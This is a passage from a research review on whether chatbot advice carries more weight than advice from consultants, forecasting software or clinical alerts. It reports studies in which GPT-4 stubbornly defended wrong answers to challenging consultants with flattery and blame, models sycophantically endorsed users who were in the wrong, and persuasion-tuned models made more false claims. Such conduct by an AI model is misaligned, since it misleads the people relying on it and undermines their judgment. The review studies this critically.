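These figures allow a rough comparison with older software. Judging by the group without AI, GPT-4 turned about 16% of right answers wrong among the untrained consultants and 29% among the trained ones. The false ECG reading, which contained no argument, turned about 22% of the residents' right decisions wrong. Choosing a brand is very different from treating a heart patient, but these figures give no sign that GPT-4's fluent reasoning was unusually persuasive.

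Many participants told BCG that they found GPT-4's reasons very convincing, and the model also defended its answers when consultants challenged them. But the consultants with GPT-4 finished sooner. Some may have missed the clue because they already had an answer and skimmed the interview notes, rather than because GPT-4's reasons persuaded them to ignore it.

A current model might well solve this case, but the result is still evidence of how skilled people treat a wrong answer from a tool that usually helps them.

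The experiment also appears to contradict the Kenyan trial, because GPT-4 helped the weaker consultants most. On the shoe tasks, the lower half improved by 31% and the upper half by 11%, according to HBS AI Institute's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). The results probably differ because consultants could submit much of what GPT-4 wrote about shoes unchanged. A shop owner with two dozen suggestions has to decide which ones fit the shop, and GPT-4 gave less help with that.

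### Fashionable strategies

Newer models have a weakness that matters more when their advice replaces a consultant's. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to choose between pairs of opposite strategies, such as competing through a distinctive product or through low prices. They ran 15,000 simulations, varying the company and the wording of the question.

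In the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, the models mostly gave the same answers whatever the company's situation. They nearly always favored distinctive products over low prices, the long term over the short term, and using AI to help workers over using it to replace them. Detailed descriptions of the company weakened these preferences only modestly. The models disagreed noticeably on just one of the seven choices, whether to explore new opportunities or exploit existing strengths. When they did not have to choose one option, they often recommended both, which can leave a company without clear priorities.

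Romasanta and colleagues think the models learned these preferences from business writing, where words like "differentiation" have pleasant associations that "commoditization" lacks. Their result shows that the advice is uniform, but not that it is wrong. If most companies would do better with a distinctive product, an adviser who always recommended one would usually be right. But that adviser would fail the exceptions, which have the most to gain from someone who looks closely at their situation.

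If three furniture makers ask the same model for a strategy and it tells them all to build a distinctive premium brand, the one with the cheapest factory may give up its only advantage, and the other two will face an extra competitor. BCG found a milder form of this similarity in 2023, when ideas from consultants who used GPT-4 were 41% less diverse than those from consultants who worked without it.

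Human consultants may be no better than chatbots. Romasanta and colleagues compare the models to junior consultants who repeat what is popular, but they tested only models. *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington, who argue that much consulting creates only an "impression of value". Clients paying for fashionable advice would lose little by getting it from a chatbot, but clients like the Indian textile firms would lose more, because those firms' consultants spent a month examining each plant before recommending anything.

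No manager saw the models' answers in this study, so it doesn't show how much weight managers would give the advice. Managers who read the same business press the models learned from may already favour these strategies, so the advice might only confirm their plans.

### Comparing chatbots with consultants and forecasting software

A fair comparison needs at least three groups making the same decision: one with a chatbot, one with the older kind of adviser and one with no advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) has this design, though its participants made decisions about donations, not business. The language model gave more facts than the human advisers and justified its recommendations more often. Yet final donations did not differ among people who had talked to the model, to a human or to nobody.

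That result counts against the idea that a talkative adviser automatically has more influence. The human and AI advisers suggested almost the same amount on average, £35.9 and £36.7, so the comparison between them was reasonably fair. But only 64% of the people with a human adviser believed they were talking to one. If the suggestions were close to what people would have given anyway, the average donation could not have shown whether the advice changed what anyone gave.

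It would be fairly easy to run a similar experiment with sales planners. All of them would first write down their own forecast. Three groups would then see the same figure from forecasting software, a chatbot or a colleague, while a fourth would reconsider without advice. This would give a weight of advice for each source, which neither the Nvidia experiment nor the studies of forecasting software provide. Including some wrong figures would show whether planners are worse at rejecting errors from a chatbot than from the other sources.

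Comparing chatbots with consultants is harder, because consultants also help carry out their advice. Researchers could repeat the Indian experiment, giving some plants a chatbot, some a written report and some an on-site team, and then count the practices each plant adopted. If the plants with a chatbot adopted more practices than those with a report, that would show that conversation or constant availability adds something. Comparing the chatbot with the on-site team would show how much still depends on having people in the factory.

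Many clients will consult both a human adviser and a chatbot. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) analyses this case mathematically, assuming that the adviser wants the client to reach a particular decision. Such an adviser has a reason to exaggerate. If a consultant wants the client to charge €110 and expects the client to split the difference with a chatbot that suggests €100, the consultant can recommend €120. The client settles on €110 and may believe that the chatbot kept the consultant in check.

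## Whether fluent wording and conversation add weight

Parra-Moyano and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT's authoritative tone helped sway the executives who asked it about Nvidia. But those executives also knew they were dealing with an AI and could ask it further questions. Either of these, or the written explanation a chatbot gives, could also add weight to its advice. Experiments that change one of these features at a time can help show which matter.

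### The label "AI"

People often give advice more weight if they think it comes from a computer, even when all they see is a number. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports an experiment in which 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then saw the same advice, 163 pounds. Some were told that this was the average guess of earlier participants, and others were told that an algorithm had calculated it from those guesses. On average, people moved their guesses 30% of the way toward the advice when it had the human label and 45% when it had the algorithm label. The gap was similar when people predicted how songs would rank in the charts (21% against 37%) and how much one stranger would like another (26% against 38%). The 119 academic researchers who were given a description of the last of these experiments predicted, on average, that people would prefer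 the human advice.

People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still give it far too little. In a further experiment, the human advice was one randomly chosen person's guess, while the algorithm's drew on 314 people's guesses. Logg and colleagues calculate that participants should have moved about halfway towards the single person's guess and adopted the algorithm's figure outright. Participants actually moved 24% of the way towards the person's guess and 34% of the way towards the algorithm's.

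The team also tested 70 professionals who worked in US national security, on questions such as whether Britain would formally start to leave the European Union before July 2017. Members of the public again gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from other people, but the professionals gave little weight to either. As a result, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm. Doctors and experienced planners would probably react more like the professionals, since they too have years of experience to set against the advice.

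People can also lose their preference for algorithms after seeing one make mistakes. In experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), which Logg and colleagues discuss, people chose between an algorithm's forecasts and a human's. Those who had seen the algorithm err chose it less often, even though it was more accurate on average, and they were more forgiving of human errors. Participants who had not seen any results either preferred the algorithm or had no clear preference, although other researchers often cite this work as evidence that people dislike algorithms in general.

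Regardless of how they write, chatbots could keep users' trust longer than older software because their mistakes may be harder to see. A planner finds out every month how wrong the forecasting software was, and a doctor sees useless drug alerts all the time. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to enter a new market may never learn whether the answer was right, so their initial good opinion of it may last.

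Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, tested whether people give advice more weight when it is labeled as ChatGPT's. They had 87 students at the University of Osaka read 30 news articles, some of them partly or wholly written by GPT-2, an early language model. The students estimated what share of each article a human had written, then saw an estimate from either ChatGPT, running GPT-4, or a fellow student. On average, they gave ChatGPT's estimates a weight of 0.592 and fellow students' estimates a weight of 0.326, although both sources were wrong by about 28 percentage points on average. The extra weight made students more likely to improve their estimates when ChatGPT's was good, and less likely to when it was poor.

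Fluent wording can't directly explain the difference, because the researchers told GPT-4 to give only a number. ChatGPT's reputation might explain it, and students may have formed their opinion of ChatGPT partly by reading its fluent answers elsewhere. They may also have expected an AI to be especially good at recognizing AI-written text.

In 2025 the researchers ran further sessions with new students, who gave a weight of 0.505 to ChatGPT's advice and 0.551 to advice from university linguists. The linguists' estimates were on average slightly less accurate than ChatGPT's. Unlike the students, the linguists had not been paid for accuracy. They are the better comparison for a hired consultant, and ChatGPT's advice got no more weight than theirs.

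### Written explanations

In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023), 118 students at Berkeley answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions in 25 subjects. For each question, they estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, saw the answer chosen by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, and could then revise their estimates. Zhang told some students that the adviser was an "AI chatbot" and others that it was an "expert". Some also read GPT-3.5's written justification.

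Neither the label nor the justification made a significant difference. Students who saw only the chatbot's answer gave it a weight of about 0.33. Calling the adviser an expert lowered this by 0.027, and adding a justification to the chatbot's answer raised it by 0.057. Both estimates are imprecise. The effect of a justification could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 0.06 to a rise of 0.17, and a rise of 0.17 would be as large as the effect of the algorithm label in the photograph experiment. Zhang's result therefore doesn't rule out that explanations add a good deal of weight.

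Students also weighted correct and incorrect advice about equally in most of the analyses. An additional analysis that accounted for their initial confidence suggests that those who read justifications could pick out the correct advice. Zhang had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating.

Experience had a clearer effect. The students learned the correct answer after every question, and they gave the chatbot's advice about 0.06 more weight for each 10-percentage-point rise in its apparent accuracy. The figure for the "expert" was 0.05, and the difference could be due to chance. In a further analysis, however, students' response to whether the adviser's most recent answer was right or wrong did depend on the label. Zhang concludes that students reacted more strongly to the adviser's record when they thought a chatbot was advising them. This is compatible with Dietvorst and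 colleagues' finding that people forgive a machine's errors less readily than a human's.

Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people had more confidence in a language model's answers when its explanations were longer, although the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. This is close to what the added-weight view predicts, but a person can become surer that a chatbot is right without giving up their own answer.

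In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of presenting GPT-4's advice. They had 101 American radiologists each diagnose 20 patients from a short description and one or more scans. One group saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Another saw five possible diagnoses, ranked by likelihood, with a brief comment on each, and a third saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. A control group worked without AI. In the table, "followed" means the radiologist gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, or the first one on its list. The ranges show how the figure varied depending on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct.

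| | Short answer | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 63 words | 209 words | 189 words |
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Followed a right diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

A list of five diagnoses seems to have misled radiologists more than the other formats did. Fluent prose probably doesn't explain this, because step-by-step reasoning was also long, and radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with it as with a short answer a third of its length. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning gave radiologists something to check, while the list looked complete and discouraged them from thinking of a sixth diagnosis. Older diagnostic programs such as QMR also produced lists.

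A weakness of the comparison is that GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format, and these were not all the same cases. The wrong diagnoses at the top of the lists may have been more plausible, and some radiologists might have reached them without help. The 12.2-point gain from step-by-step reasoning is also partly due to GPT-4 being right more often in that format. Reasoning still had an advantage when the researchers adjusted for GPT-4's errors. But in cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, radiologists were about 94% accurate with the reasoning and 96% with the list.

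### The same advice in a chat and on a dashboard

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) came close to testing conversation directly. In the study, 306 people judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy. For each of ten applications, participants first decided alone, then saw an AI model's prediction and could change their answer. The model was right 70% of the time.

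One group saw only the model's prediction. The other four groups could also get the same five kinds of explanation for it, such as which facts about the applicant had counted most or what change would have reversed the prediction. One of the four opened these on a dashboard, two picked questions from menus in a scripted chat, and one typed questions to GPT-4, which explained the results in its own words. GPT-4 had no part in making the prediction.

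| | Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 31% | 57% | 62% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 57% | 29% | 65% | 34 minutes |
| Scripted chat | 58% | 23% | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Scripted chat about the user's own reasons | 57% | 26% | 64% | 45 minutes |
| GPT-4 chat | 57% | 11% | 63% | 62 minutes |

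Explanations nearly doubled how often people switched to the AI's answer, but whether they came in a chat or on a dashboard made no difference. People who could ask GPT-4 anything switched no more often than people looking at charts, although they spent almost twice as long on the study. According to the paper's abstract, the chat improved users' understanding and trust, but in the tests the scripted chats did not differ significantly from the dashboard on either.

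When the advice was wrong, people who had been right at first kept their answer 29% of the time with the dashboard and only 11% of the time with GPT-4. He and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 made over-reliance worse. However, their registered plan did not include the GPT-4 group, and the 11% is hard to take literally. It implies that people switched 89% of the time when the advice was wrong, yet by a matching measure they switched only 48% of the time when it was right. People were probably not so much more drawn to wrong advice. Each participant saw only about three wrong predictions, so some probably never had a right answer that the AI contradicted, and the average depends on how the researchers scored those participants.

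Research before ChatGPT found that conversation made advice more influential. Hildebrand and Bergner (2020), in *Conversational robo advisors as surrogates of trust*, ran four studies of robo-advisers, which are programs that ask about a customer's finances and then recommend investments. One version used an ordinary questionnaire, while the other took turns with the customer and added the small acknowledgements people use to show they are listening. Customers trusted the conversational version more and thought better of the firm behind it. They were also more likely to accept its recommendations, even ones that were objectively wrong or involved higher annual fees.

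Hildebrand and Bergner attribute this to affective trust, a feeling of being on good terms with the adviser rather than a belief in its competence. That may be why their result differs from that of the loan experiment, in which the chat was about how a model worked. The order was different too. The investors chatted before receiving a recommendation, while participants in the loan study had already committed to an answer.

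People may also find information more believable when it is presented as part of a conversation. In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, participants rated the same information as more credible when it appeared to come from ChatGPT or the voice assistant Alexa than when it appeared on a Wikipedia page. They only watched or listened to someone else's exchange, so the effect on people who take part could be larger or smaller.

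*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* found no overall difference in credibility between a chatbot exchange and an article with the same text. But readers found false health information more credible in the chatbot exchange than in the article. They also found it more credible when it was presented as a forum discussion between people, so the conversational layout may matter more than the AI. The study does not show that readers would act on information they found credible.

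Conversation can also make people more suspicious. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* describes an experiment in which people judged how likely they were to eat at a restaurant whose inspection grade was sometimes missing. They reacted more negatively to a missing grade in a conversation than in a Yelp-style listing. A chatbot that avoids a question may therefore lose influence where a table with an empty cell would not.

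There is little evidence on whether doctors respond more to a chat than to a dashboard. In *Human-Algorithmic Interaction Using a Large Language Model-Augmented Artificial Intelligence Clinical Decision Support* (Rajashekar, Shin and colleagues, 2024), 31 junior doctors and medical students worked in 12 teams to treat a mannequin with suspected bleeding in the upper digestive tract. Every team had a dashboard with a predicted risk, and some teams, chosen at random, also had a chatbot. The chatbot, GutGPT, used one of OpenAI's GPT models to explain the prediction and answer questions about treatment guidelines. The study was too small for reliable statistical comparisons, and it focused on how people used the tools rather than whether the chatbot changed their decisions.

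In interviews, nine participants said the dashboard's graphs were hard to interpret, and many found the chatbot easier to use. But seven thought the chatbot's answers were too long, a complaint that clinicians at Penda had also made about their first chatbot. One emergency doctor expected to use it only for patients they were a little unsure about, because reading the replies took too long. One student trusted the dashboard's numbers more than the chatbot's words. Half of the junior doctors who led a team said GutGPT's recommendations had not affected their decisions, while one student said they followed its suggestions even when they disagreed.

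### Whether fluency itself adds weight

None of these experiments isolates the effect of fluency. Researchers would have to present the same facts and reasons under the same label, in polished prose to some people and clumsy prose to others. The explanations in the loan study and the reasoning shown to radiologists also contained information, which is a good reason to move towards the advice. If a loan officer changes a decision after reading that the model rejected an applicant for lack of a credit history, the missing history may have persuaded them rather than the wording. The conversational robo-adviser differed from the questionnaire in pace, tone and friendliness at once.

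The evidence fits least well with the view that fluent wording and conversation add weight to advice. Students in Osaka gave ChatGPT's advice nearly twice as much weight as their peers' advice without reading any text from it, and a chat with GPT-4 led to no more switching than a dashboard did. Supporters of the view could reply that people come to think well of a chatbot after months of fluent answers, and then give its advice more weight even when it is only a number. Researchers could test this by measuring how much weight new users give a chatbot's numbers, having half of them use it for ordinary writing tasks for some weeks, and then measuring both groups again.

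The continuity view fits the national security professionals, who discounted advice from every source. It does not explain why members of the public and students gave more weight to advice from machines than from other people, although neither group had a professional reputation or legal liability to worry about. If the delivery view is right, wording should matter little once timing and accuracy are equal. In the robo-adviser studies, however, a few friendly acknowledgements and a turn-taking format seem to have made customers more willing to accept even bad recommendations. Supporters of the delivery view could count the format as part of delivery, but that would make the view much harder to distinguish from the claim that how a chatbot talks gives its advice more weight.

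## Whether personalization, agreement and persuasion add weight

A drug alert usually contradicts the doctor who sees it, and it can't respond if the doctor objects. A chatbot can tailor its answer to the user, agree with a plan the user already has, or defend advice the user has questioned. Researchers have tested all three behaviors, but mostly on political opinions and personal disputes rather than prescriptions or budgets.

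### Personalization

A chatbot can use the facts of a case, such as a patient's kidney function, when it suggests a dose. These facts make the advice more accurate, so people have good reason to follow it more often. A plain alert can use them too, as the alerts that took account of potassium results did. A chatbot can also tailor its argument to the person who receives it, for example by explaining the dose with sailing comparisons to a doctor who sails. This could make people follow the advice more often without making the advice any better.

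In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this kind of tailoring on nearly 77,000 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues. The newest models were GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and Grok-3. In the simplest form of personalization, the model received the participant's first rating and the reasons for it. More elaborate forms also used details such as age, gender and party to train the model or to select its most promising replies.

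Personalization moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on average, and no personalization method added more than 1 point, compared with an average shift of 9.4 points across all conditions. Other changes had much larger effects. Post-training, which is further training that shapes how a model responds, raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. Changing the instructions raised it by up to 27%, and the most persuasive instruction was to give plenty of facts and evidence.

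The more persuasive versions also tended to be less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Persuasiveness depended on the number of claims, and each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to have helped, because telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

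*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* appears to show a far larger effect of personalization. In the study, 900 people took part in short debates against either a person or GPT-4, and some opponents had information about the participant's background. When GPT-4 had this information, it was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time, excluding ties, which is an 81% increase in odds.

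But this figure compares a personalized GPT-4 with human opponents, so it includes every other advantage GPT-4 had over them. Hackenburg and colleagues compared personalized models with non-personalized ones, which isolates the effect of personalization. The debates were also spread over 12 conditions, and the true increase in odds could be anywhere from 26% to 161%.

Tailoring can also backfire. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized donation appeals beat generic ones in one study but not in another, and appeals tailored to a different kind of person from the recipient did worse than generic ones in both. A chatbot that misjudges its user could therefore have less influence than one that doesn't tailor its advice.

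In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) studied something closer to a business decision. They asked 407 people whether to approve a risk budget that experts had recommended for a fictional flood barrier. Participants then chatted with an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which gave everyone the same arguments against the experts' recommendation. For half of them, it explained the arguments in terms of their job, studies or hobbies. Half also got a warm version, with praise and emojis.

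The plain, neutral assistant was the most persuasive. A tailored version of it lowered confidence in the experts by about 7 points less on a 100-point scale. The researchers suggest that the added comparisons diluted the arguments or made the assistant seem to be trying to persuade. An assistant that was both warm and tailored did about as well as the plain one.

None of this detectably changed decisions. Across versions, 54% to 60% of participants who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat, while 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approval. That is a lot of influence for an untailored assistant. But participants had nothing at stake and no knowledge of the project, and the assistant spoke last. A second expert making the same arguments might have changed as many minds.

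One possible reply, which Yazan and colleagues attribute to Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, is that tailoring to people's demographics or opinions shouldn't work if people don't care much about those traits, and that tailoring to personality or moral values is more promising. These experiments also gave the models only a few facts about each person, so they don't show what a chatbot could do with months of a user's conversations.

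### Chatbots against human persuaders

Chatbot advice could also carry more weight because the chatbot argues better than a person would. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested this with a quiz. Participants earned money for correct answers to ten two-option questions. Some worked alone, and others chatted about each question with a partner, either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The partner argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others, and human partners were paid for persuading participants. Participants with a partner knew that it could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

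People who worked alone answered 70.2% of the questions correctly. The table shows the share of correct answers among those with a partner.

| | Partner argued for the right answer | Partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human partner | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude influenced people more than human partners did, whether the advice was right or wrong. Its right advice corrected about 41% of the answers people would have got wrong working alone, and its wrong advice spoiled about 22% of those they would have got right. For human partners, the figures were 26% and 11%. People could therefore tell Claude's good advice from its bad advice to some extent, but Claude's wrong advice was about twice as likely as a human's to turn a right answer into a wrong one. The false ECG reading came with no argument, yet it spoiled about as large a share of the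 residents' right decisions as Claude's wrong advice did.

On the first quiz question, people were about 13 percentage points more likely to choose the answer Claude argued for than the one a human argued for, but the gap narrowed by about a point with each further question. Quiz takers who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed Claude 60.5% of the time after that, down from 72.6%. In the same situation with a human partner, people followed the partner almost as often as before. A planner who uses a chatbot every day has many more chances than a quiz taker to catch its mistakes, if the mistakes are visible. The result also depends on the model, because DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive overall than the human partners.

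Newer models have changed opinions more than a campaign advertisement did. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two American experiments with 19,145 participants. In the first, a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support for cheaper college tuition for immigrants without legal status by 13.5 percentage points. Conversations with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 raised it by 20.3 points on average. The chatbots wrote about 600 words in a typical conversation, so they could make a much longer case than the video.

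The second experiment had no advertisement for comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4. Instructing the models to use facts did not make them more persuasive overall, although it had been the most effective instruction in the British experiments. It cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0, so the best way to make one model persuasive may not work for another.

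A skilled person who can reply is a stronger comparison for AI than a video. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had time to prepare and could win up to £1,000, but they moved opinions by 4.6 points less than the AI models did. After coaching in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, they were still 4.1 points behind. The models used across the project included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20.

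The gap disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to messages as short and slow as the debaters'. Without limits, the AI answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. The limits reduced the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants rarely noticed when claims were false, and false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones.

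These results support the added-weight view in that recent chatbots can be more persuasive than skilled debaters in writing. But this advantage seems to come from the amount of information they give, so a chatbot restricted to a short paragraph loses most of it. Clinicians at Penda mostly chose to read no more than a paragraph.

The effects also faded. At a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. This matters more for a company strategy that managers have to keep to for years than for a prescription that a doctor writes within minutes.

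Persuasion can also affect what people do with money. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, professional fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 by about 21 pence. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* found that talking to a model made no difference to final donations. Different instructions may partly explain why the two results differ, since researchers in the fundraising experiment had told Claude to raise money.

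### When consultants challenged GPT-4

Randazzo and colleagues' warning about persuasion bombing comes from a study of 72 BCG consultants who tried to check GPT-4's answers. According to Walsh, the researchers logged 4,339 prompts. The consultants had to recommend which of a fictional company's clothing brands to invest in, apparently the same case that misled many GPT-4 users in BCG's 2023 experiment.

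GPT-4 defended its answer more intensely as the consultants pushed harder. It first added statistics and analysis to support its original conclusion. If a consultant persisted, it apologized, flattered them and promised to be more careful, but kept the conclusion. After further questions, it used a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and emotion. For example, it might describe an error as minor or blame the consultant for not supplying the data.

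The size of the study is a little unclear. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives 244 consultants. Possibly 244 people used GPT-4 and only 72 of them challenged it. That would also mean about 18 prompts per person instead of 60, which is more plausible.

Downes (2026), who writes about learning and technology, objects that the researchers tested a model from 2023. The objection is reasonable because later models may concede more readily or argue more skilfully. He also doubts that the case has a correct answer. If it has none, GPT-4 was not wrong to defend its answer. However, if the case is the one from the 2023 experiment, most of the consultants without AI chose the brand that its designers considered right, though real investment decisions are seldom that clear.

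Downes adds that GPT-4 did roughly what people do when asked to validate an answer. The number of tactics it used is therefore evidence of a fault only to the extent that it should have changed its answer. If a consultant asks "are you sure about the margins?", a good analyst will show the calculation, but the researchers would count the same reply from GPT-4 as an appeal to logic. An adviser who was right would also give more reasons when challenged more often.

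Counting persuasion tactics doesn't show whether they changed anyone's decision. In the 2023 experiment, consultants with GPT-4 were wrong more often than those without it, but some may have accepted its first answer. To attribute the errors to GPT-4's later arguments, researchers would need to know what each consultant believed before and after challenging it.

There is some evidence that arguing back is a poor way to persuade. Chen, Kalla and Le had GPT-5.2 rate the tactics in 4,790 political conversations and found that participants' opinions moved less when the chatbot rebutted them more. This correlation may not be causal, because a chatbot has more to rebut when a participant is stubborn. Still, it doesn't support the idea that people generally give in when a chatbot keeps arguing.

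### Advice that agrees with the user

A chatbot may not need arguments to influence users if it tells them what they want to hear. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, compared the answers of 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, with people's answers to requests for personal advice. The models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than people did. In 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

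The team then tested how agreement affects people. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's behaviour as justified for some participants and unjustified for others. Those with the agreeing version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model 8% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again.

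The experiment had no group that received neutral advice or no advice, so some of the one-point difference may have come from the critical version making people doubt themselves rather than from the agreeing version making them surer. A separate experiment with invented conflicts gave similar results, and a friendlier tone did not change how right people thought they were.

Users' greater willingness to return could matter as much as the change in their conviction. An adviser that people consult every day can affect more decisions than one they consult once a year, even if each answer carries no more weight.

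Measuring influence by how often people follow advice can be misleading when the adviser tends to agree with them. Suppose 100 managers each ask for an opinion on a plan they favour. An agreeable chatbot endorses every plan, and every manager goes ahead. A more independent adviser objects to 40 of the plans and persuades 10 managers to drop theirs. The adherence rate is 100% for the chatbot, which changed no decisions, and 70% for the other adviser, which changed 10.

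The weight of advice can't be calculated when the advice equals the first estimate. A chatbot that endorses a manager's plan may still have an effect, because without the endorsement some managers might hesitate, start smaller or ask a colleague. Researchers could detect this only by measuring confidence and observing what similar managers do without the endorsement.

Someone who asks a chatbot for advice may mistake its agreement for an independent opinion, whereas executives who hire consultants to approve a decision already made know they are buying approval. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people described the model that agreed with them as objective or fair about as often as the critical one.

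The same thing can happen in medicine. At Penda, GPT-4o endorsed wrong treatments, and the tool that Everett and colleagues tested repeated doctors' own diagnoses. Both would count as successful persuasion in a record of whether clinicians followed the advice.

Whether the user or the chatbot gives a view first may explain why GPT-4 stubbornly defended its answers to consultants while similar models agreed with people about their personal disputes. People who describe a quarrel usually reveal which side they are on before the chatbot responds. Consultants who ask it to analyse a spreadsheet may get its recommendation before they have formed a view, and it then defends that recommendation. If this explanation is right, chatbots are more likely to agree with managers who state their plan first and to argue with those who ask an open question.

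### From politics and private life to clinics and companies

In most of the persuasion experiments, the researchers told the model to change people's minds. A hospital or company normally sets up a chatbot to help its user, so the results apply most directly where the chatbot's operator has something to sell. Participants also risked little by changing a rating on a scale, and a change of a few points may not alter a decision. In the flood-barrier experiment, tailoring and warmth affected people's confidence in the experts but not their choices.

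Time is another obstacle, especially for doctors. The conversations in the debater experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes, longer than a typical visit at Penda without the warnings. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would often sustain such conversations outside a paid survey. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less). None of these experiments tested specialists on their own subject.

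Some people also resist chatbots because of their beliefs about what chatbots are. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) describes conversations in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Some participants dismissed it as naive or gullible for believing official sources. A doctor who thinks a chatbot knows only what is in textbooks could dismiss its advice on similar grounds, however well it argues.

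Managers resemble the participants more closely than doctors do. They often have time for a long exchange, and many of their questions have no answer that anyone can check that day. They also tend to arrive with a plan, much as people who ask about a quarrel arrive with their own side of it, so the results on agreement probably apply to them better than the results on persuasion. A doctor who already favours a diagnosis is in a similar position, but usually only until the test results come back.

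## Whether breadth gives chatbots influence that narrow tools lacked

A tool's influence is its reach, the share of decisions it advises on, multiplied by its weight, the share of those decisions it changes. Breadth mainly affects reach, while wording, agreement and persuasion affect weight. A broad tool can therefore change far more decisions than a drug alert, even if people follow its advice no more readily.

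### Reach multiplied by weight

In the hospitals that Bryant and colleagues studied, 18,354 medication orders produced 2,455 alerts, or about 13.4 per 100 orders. Doctors heeded 175 of the alerts (7.1%), so the alerts changed at most about 1% of orders.

HealthExec's *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts* reports the same measures for another system, from research led by Karen Nanji. In that study, 2,004,069 orders produced 157,483 alerts, and clinicians overrode 82,889 of them. A smaller share of orders produced alerts, but clinicians heeded nearly half of those alerts.

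| | Reach | Weight | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts in Bryant and colleagues' hospitals | 13.4% of orders | 7.1% | 1.0% of orders |
| Alerts in the system Nanji's team studied | 7.9% of orders | 47.4% | 3.7% of orders |
| GPT-4o warnings at Penda, after coaching | 100% of visits | about 20% | about 20% of visits |

A tool can influence only the decisions it applies to. Even if clinicians had followed every alert, the first system could have changed at most 13.4% of orders, and the second at most 7.9%.

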